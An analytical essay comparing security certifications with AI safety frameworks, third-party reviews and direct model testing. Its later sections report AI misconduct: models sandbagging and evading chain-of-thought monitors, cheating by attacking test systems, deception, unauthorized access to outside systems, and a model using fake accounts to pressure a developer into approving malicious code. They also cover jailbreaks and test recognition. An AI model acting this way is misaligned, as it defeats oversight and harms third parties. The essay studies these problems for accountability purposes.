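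The researchers then checked 1,203 real shops with 17 tests that would not disrupt them. They found at least one violation at 94% of the shops and a disqualifying violation at 86%. These figures show that many shops do not meet the standard, but not whether meeting it helps. To find out, researchers would have to compare break-ins at shops that actually comply with break-ins at shops that do not.

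A certificate also covers things a scan cannot test, such as how merchants store card numbers. The study did not examine the on-site audits that check these things at large merchants. Those audits do not guarantee safety either. The American retailer Target was marked as compliant when it lost data on 40 million cards in 2013.

### Seals for trustworthy websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified organisations with uncertified ones. The study covered about half a million popular websites and used automated tests from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised, to find out which sites sent excessive email, distributed harmful programs or linked to sites that did.

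Anderson and Fuloria cite this study, in which sites with TRUSTe's seal failed more than twice as often as sites without it. Complex sites have more ways to fail, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. Among these, the sites with the seal still did worse.

A competing privacy seal from BBBOnLine did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites failing, or about 1%. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. This suggests that a stricter check produces a more informative certificate, but the evidence is thin. At the average failure rate of 2.5%, about seven of BBBOnLine's sites would be expected to fail, and there would be roughly a 7% chance of three or fewer failing. The seal also attracted few websites,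 and BBBOnLine later closed it to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and Edelman's findings could still hold. A poor website might improve enough to get the seal and still be worse than the average site that never applied. TRUSTe's rules also did not limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail Edelman's test.

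### Which process evidence predicts results

Process evidence seems most useful when it shows that a developer followed a specific rule and it is clear why that rule prevents a particular flaw. Using a memory-safe language is the best-supported example. Constant-time calculation is another, though the evidence for it here comes from one flaw and one competitor's statement. General grades, such as assurance levels, are much weaker evidence, since a higher level hardly predicts how many flaws people will find and only modestly predicts their severity.

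A better test of the laboratories would use the same method as the fake shop. Researchers could plant flaws in several chips and send them to different laboratories without revealing where the flaws were. This would measure how often a laboratory finds a flaw and whether laboratories miss the same ones. If two laboratories each find half the flaws and their misses are independent, about a quarter of the flaws should escape both. If nearly half escape both, the laboratories tend to miss the same flaws, and hiring a third may not help much.

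For organisations, the study would have to count break-ins. Insurers are well placed to do this because they ask customers about their security and later learn which of them suffer losses. But claims records alone would not show whether a security measure prevents break-ins. Companies that use multi-factor authentication might claim less often because it stops attackers, or because well-run companies are more likely to adopt it. Some companies may also exaggerate their security to get a lower premium.

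An insurer could avoid this problem by choosing customers at random and paying for them to become certified. If 10% of the other customers had a break-in each year and certification halved that rate, the insurer would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% had a break-in each year, it would need about 4,700 in each group. The insurer would also have to investigate both groups equally carefully, because certified companies might have better monitoring and discover more of their own break-ins.

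## What AI safety frameworks and documented training procedures certify

An insurer could not run such a trial on AI developers, because only a few companies build the most capable models and the harms that worry regulators most have not happened yet. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers publish, including their AI safety frameworks and documented training procedures. Neither kind of document is a certificate, because the developer usually writes it, carries it out and judges the result. But laws in California and the European Union now rely on frameworks, and some outside auditors want to check the claims in them.

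### How a safety framework works

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that follow roughly the same steps. The company defines a dangerous capability, tests whether a model has it, adds protections if it does, and decides whether to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create a known threat. It is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

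The process for a new model runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since attackers may find a way around refusals. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group whose members the company's leadership appoints. It decides whether the model has reached the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as tests by outside experts.
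3. If the model has reached the threshold, staff write a second report on how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Designing a working attack proves that a model has the capability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. Herley described the same asymmetry for security.

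Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth, which Anthropic defines partly in numbers, concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If larger computers and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the gain would have to reach about 81-fold (9 × 9).

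A precisely defined threshold can still be hard to test. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite its decision, it published a report on the risk of sabotage.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, decide what to do about the risks, and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

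Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Before launching a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that the remaining risk is manageable (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale use by its own staff. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, to spot less extreme risks earlier.

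### The first model rated Critical

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set no standard for the safeguards on a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt development until the company had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter isolation from the internet, wider monitoring and a hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.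 Smaller-scale training continued, so it is debatable whether these measures amounted to a halt.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence was that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI wrote that safeguards for such a model had to stop malicious users from developing attacks like these, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It concluded in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and released the model two days later.

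Part of the evidence for the safeguards came from tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59% (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and account monitoring, so the actual figure could be much lower.

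The refusal rate is an outcome metric that is useful for comparing the two models. But neither the framework nor the announcement contains a pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

### Promises about process and promises about results

Some of the commitments in these frameworks concern what the company will do, and others concern what its safeguards will achieve.

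| Commitment | Developer | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic | Process |
| Commission a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures | Anthropic | Process |
| Send test results to an internal advisory group before release | OpenAI | Process |
| Review a safety case before launching a model that reaches a critical level | Google DeepMind | Process, though the safety case argues for a result |
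| Keep filters against weapons requests at least as robust as the first version | Anthropic | Result |
| Develop its own testing until it finds jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | Anthropic | Result |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a High model | OpenAI | Result, with no stated pass mark |

Anthropic's promise about bounty hunters is fairly easy to test. If its own testers find nine serious jailbreaks in a month and the bounty hunters find twelve in the same safeguards, the company has not met its goal. OpenAI's promise is harder to test, because two careful people could look at the same evidence and disagree about what is sufficient.

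OpenAI lists ways to measure safeguards. One is how often hired attackers succeed with a given amount of resources, which is close to Schechter's cost to break. But OpenAI offers these measures as examples and doesn't commit to any of them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework is not much of a commitment. The Astra decision supports this criticism, because OpenAI published measurements but had made no earlier promise that readers could compare them with.

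OpenAI has since adopted a more specific rule for its internal monitoring. If the system raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could test this by staging a breach and timing the response.

Process commitments are usually easier to check. Anthropic says its yearly outside review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its own compliance review in 2024 found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The delay could be found by checking dates and hardly mattered. The missing techniques were potentially more serious because they could make a model look less capable than it was, although Anthropic judged that risk to be low.

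Anthropic also promises to get an outside review of its reasoning when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information. A reviewer could object that the safeguards are too weak even if the company had followed every procedure.

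The frameworks also rely partly on ordinary security certificates. OpenAI says the practices it uses to protect High models from theft align with ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, among other standards, and that outside auditors check them regularly. This evidence about OpenAI's controls has the same limits as it would for any other company.

### Who may change the rules

AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, whereas a vendor seeking a Common Criteria certificate can choose which claims to make but cannot change the standard. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

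Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has changed substantially. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

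Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the other company's. The protection that these frameworks promise therefore depends partly on what rivals do.

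### What training documents record

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations that no instruction covers.

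The Model Spec is evidence of how OpenAI intends ChatGPT to behave. If ChatGPT deceives a user about whether it has finished a task, the user can point to the section on honesty to show that this is a defect rather than a choice by OpenAI. Without the document, the company could say afterwards that almost any behaviour was deliberate. But the Model Spec does not show how often ChatGPT deceives people. Moving from detailed rules to values may also make violations harder to identify, since it is easier to check whether an answer is under 200 words than whether it shows care.

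In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework, which therefore has no threshold for it. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through measures such as the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework, so its staff have to judge whether a model is dangerously good at changing people's beliefs.

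Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character that the company wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic also uses the text in training. Claude writes practice conversations and rates possible answers according to the constitution, and later versions learn from the results. This gives readers some reason to expect the constitution to influence Claude's behaviour, but they cannot tell how strongly, or whether another part of the training counteracted it.

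An auditor with access to internal records could check part of this. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training data or methods that conflict with the constitution. If the search worked well, it would show whether the company had trained Claude as it described. Tests would still have to show whether the training had succeeded.

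Developers usually publish such tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the one for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If there were 100 independent tests, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on Astra's rate of attempted cheating at about 3%, but only in situations like those tested.

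The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, they make the other results harder to interpret, because some of the fall in flags could be due to monitors missing more. That would not explain the results of the hacking exercises if OpenAI recorded what the models actually did.

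Developers normally publish a system card when a model is ready for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that they should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

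### Legal duties

GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 does not set the capability thresholds or specify how well a safeguard must work, so each developer still writes the commitments that the state enforces and can limit its obligations by promising less.

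The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives them a way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and send regulators a report on each model. They also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable testers despite reasonable efforts. This testing requirement goes further than California's law, although the exceptions could matter a great deal while qualified testers are scarce.

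In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit these requirements. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, and although they overlap, the two can define catastrophic risk differently. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 100 people would meet that definition but fall well short of the "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation.

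### Certificates and policy indexes

Developers can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained one. As under ISO/IEC 27001, each organisation chooses controls to suit its own risks. The certificate is evidence that a company has people and procedures for dealing with AI risks, but the standard sets no minimum score for a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

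Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria, has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. A bank might use it to choose a customer service agent, for which the main worries are probably wrong answers and leaked data rather than biological weapons. If insurers used the certification to set premiums, they could eventually compare insurance claims involving certified and uncertified agents, which would be much better evidence than the certificate alone.

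Several outside organisations grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades, and no company did better than a C+ in 2025. The French organisation SaferAI scores how well companies manage risk. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish a transparency index with 100 indicators.

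Like BSIMM and other maturity models, these indexes can show a company that its competitors do something it does not. But much of what they grade is policy and disclosure. On a transparency index, a developer that reports a 50% failure rate for its safeguards earns the same credit for disclosure as one that reports 1%. That is reasonable for measuring transparency, but it does not rank developers by safety.

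### AI Assurance Levels

An index based on public documents cannot establish whether they are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' claims with access to confidential information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit provides.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
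| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
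| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer tests its safeguards three times and gives the auditor only the best result. At AAL-1, the auditor could find mistakes in that test but might never learn about the other two. At AAL-2, internal records or staff interviews might reveal them, unless the developer had carefully hidden them. Only AAL-4 is supposed to rule out such concealment. An auditor at that level might compare the developer's account of its work with records of its computer use, since a secret training run would need a lot of computing power.

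Higher assurance levels require deeper access, which can include the model's internals, the training process and records of management decisions. This access presumably makes audits slower and more expensive, and it creates a security risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the company may see.

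They also think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Auditors would therefore examine things that change slowly, such as management, periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. A finding would lapse when one of its main assumptions stopped being true. By comparison, BSI's certificate for Infineon's chip lasts five years.

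An AAL measures how deeply auditors examined a developer, not what they found. An AAL-1 audit could find no serious problems at one developer, while an AAL-2 audit finds that a rival's safeguards are easy to bypass. An EAL also measures depth of scrutiny, but a product gets a certificate at that level only after a Common Criteria laboratory reaches a favourable verdict. Reading "AAL-2" as a mark of quality would therefore be a worse mistake than reading a firewall's EAL4 certificate that way. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the conclusions and scope along with the level, which should help if people read more than the number.

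### RAND's security levels

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published a scale for security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably withstand |
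|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

For SL4, RAND envisioned an attacker with roughly 100 specialists who spend a year and up to $10 million on a single operation. A safe's rating similarly specifies the burglar's tools and time. Specifying the attacker also makes a security claim refutable. If a criminal group steals the weights from a developer that claims SL3, the claim was probably wrong, even if the developer's paperwork was good.

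Anthropic uses the scale in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers whose models could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research would probably need security roughly in line with SL4, but it does not promise to reach SL4 itself. Its own plan for the AI research threshold includes ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and in April 2026 it reported meeting a goal to launch them. Launching a project is process evidence, because a company can do it without becoming harder to steal from.

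Verifying a level is difficult because a developer can hire experts to imitate a criminal group, but can't easily test itself against a year-long attack by a foreign intelligence service. RAND therefore also listed security measures for each level, such as strict limits on who can copy the weights. An auditor would probably check many of these measures and infer from them that the developer could withstand the attacker. Much of the evidence would therefore still be about process, even though the level is a claim about a result.

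Attackers can also improve while the developer's defences stay the same. A criminal group using a model like Astra might be able to do what only a state could do in 2024. The measures that once justified SL3 would then no longer be enough to keep the group out.

Naming the attackers at least makes it clear when a developer lowers its standard. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to the security standard it was then using, which already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change log showed that the standard now also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

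## Whether AI safety frameworks share the weaknesses of security certification

AI safety frameworks may share some weaknesses of security certificates but not others. Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, while few firewall buyers have a laboratory to test the product they buy. However, Anthropic could narrow its own security standard by editing a footnote, and no firewall vendor could do that to Common Criteria.

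### The developer writes the standard

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an argument about Anthropic's safety frameworks between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the current Responsible Scaling Policy drops Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. He also criticised a second, weaker framework, which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance and which has no binding rules on models it uses only internally.

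Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as strict filters against biological weapons and support for California's SB 53. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. But they don't resolve Calvin's complaint, because a policy this flexible also allows Anthropic to stop making such decisions.

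Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and one for new chemical and biological weapons. Even when a developer writes its own thresholds, outsiders can dispute whether its models have crossed them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

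Critics like Calvin would prefer commitments that a company cannot drop. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants shared standards too, but doubts that anyone is ready to write them. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and Cotra considers companies' claims on the subject "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Common Criteria was easier to write because it could at least list functions, such as logins and access control, that most secure products need.

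### METR's October 2026 review

When outsiders review Anthropic's reasoning instead of its models, its Risk Report plays much the same role as a vendor's security target.

The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports the new rating with several claims, including these:

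- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model in all situations.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if Anthropic has missed misalignment that appears only in some situations.

Anthropic supports the claim about severe misalignment with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to cause trouble, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It calls missed misalignment "unlikely" given the earlier models or the tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models. Anthropic therefore seems to treat its training process as weaker evidence than its tests.

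Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence would miss severe misalignment one time in five. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it about once in 600 cases (0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.0016). But if a model that recognised tests could make all four misleading, together they would catch little more misalignment than one would alone.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their review was closer to checking a vendor's security target than to testing the product. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

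The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

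It makes sense to give capability limits more weight than arguments from training. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, nobody needs to know whether it would try, whereas an argument from training depends on what the model learned. Outsiders can also check capabilities more easily. In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists evidence such as difficult challenge tasks, public information about how models perform in real use, and notable absences of evidence. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, but to hide a capability it would also have to do badly for a great many users who want its best work.

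METR (2026) had used similar reasoning in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small survey about how its staff used the model and counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that the model couldn't do the work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on limited model capabilities and doubted conclusions that might have been affected by models recognizing that they were being tested.

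An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker with each more capable model, even if the developer's framework and training stay the same. In the same way, a safe's owner may be right to trust it while the local burglars have only hand tools, but has to reconsider once somebody buys a cutting torch.

Developers' control over the scope of evaluation seems less of a problem in AI safety frameworks than in Common Criteria, because reviewers can criticise what a developer leaves out, which a Common Criteria laboratory has much less freedom to do. In May, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

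Anthropic also included information that a vendor with a narrow security target could have left out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it with disclosing alarming facts that it did not have to reveal, such as that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and had once failed to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources. It also disclosed a gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons that went unnoticed for eleven months. These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, but the gap supports the critics of process evidence, because an outsider who sent test requests every month might have found it much sooner.

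### The developer admits the assessor

Common Criteria laboratories take money from the vendors they evaluate. METR refuses cash from AI developers, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too dependent on Anthropic. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

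Amodei compared evaluators who work inside an AI company to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

Gyges's points about staffing and authority are hard to dispute, but METR's reviews have included unfavorable findings. In May, METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it said that the company's models might have crossed a threshold. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in its May, October and November reviews. Those ratings may have been right, and outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have disagreed.

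METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. They also received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

But deeper access for assessors can leave readers with less to check. METR's researchers say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, but readers have to trust their interpretation, much as buyers of Infineon's chip have to trust a technical report that BSI does not publish.

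Cotra considers public evidence the best protection against friendly evaluators, because it lets other scientists judge the quality of an investigation. Brundage and colleagues suggest rules to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The licensing of Common Criteria laboratories suggests that the power to withdraw accreditation will do little good if nobody uses it.

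### Judgement at one moment

Anthropic reassesses its models at least twice a year, far more often than a vendor has to renew a Common Criteria certificate. METR prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to reviews of individual models at release. Such assessments can cover a model that a company uses internally for months before releasing it, or never releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR internal models and non-public information.

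These assessments can still arrive late. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold. This was 16 weeks after the date the assessment covered, and such a delay makes an early warning much less useful. Reviewers could work faster, but they might then have to settle for a review as light as the one in October.

### A search that can miss things

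In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic had found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company discovered this set in August while preparing material for METR.

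The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The first search failed much as a Common Criteria evaluation does when it overlooks an unlisted component. Anthropic corrected it with a search more than 3,000 times as large, a scale no laboratory of human evaluators could match. But the wider search could still miss an incident if its initial scan missed the signs or Claude did not recognise the problem. Claude might also share blind spots with the models whose work it was checking, just as Infineon's evaluators may have shared a belief about which calculations were safe.

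### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

APACS kept its payment terminals in shops after researchers showed how to tap one. OpenAI, by contrast, decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after bad test results. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

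The best example of a safety framework being more than paperwork is OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product because of how it behaved in tests. More documentation would not have fixed that behavior.

It is less clear how much credit the Preparedness Framework deserves, because deception is not one of the three areas it tracks. Jain's team may have relied on a separate standard or on its own judgement. In its explanation, OpenAI also gave no figure for how much deception it would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether the next model will be held to the same limit. They also don't know how many earlier models narrowly passed.

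### Testing a model directly

Testers can run the same AI model thousands of times from the same starting point, and can attack its safeguards without the developer's design documents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that the time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, and that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

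These totals resemble the ratings for safes. They show that one set of safeguards was much harder to beat than another, at least for AISI's experts using the tools available then. A compliance audit of the same developers might have found that both models had filters and staff to maintain them.

Direct tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious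 Code* (2026) describes one of these runs, in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

Nine out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 10% and 35%. Nobody could have worked out this rate by reading Anthropic's framework or constitution. But the figure comes from one kind of task and a model without its usual safeguards, so it doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

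### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, even if its developer never intended this. A firewall would filter traffic differently in a laboratory only if somebody had programmed it to.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The two explanations are that Anthropic's training had improved and that the newer models were better at recognising tests. If training is the reason, customers should see the improvement too, but they may not if the models were just better at recognising tests.

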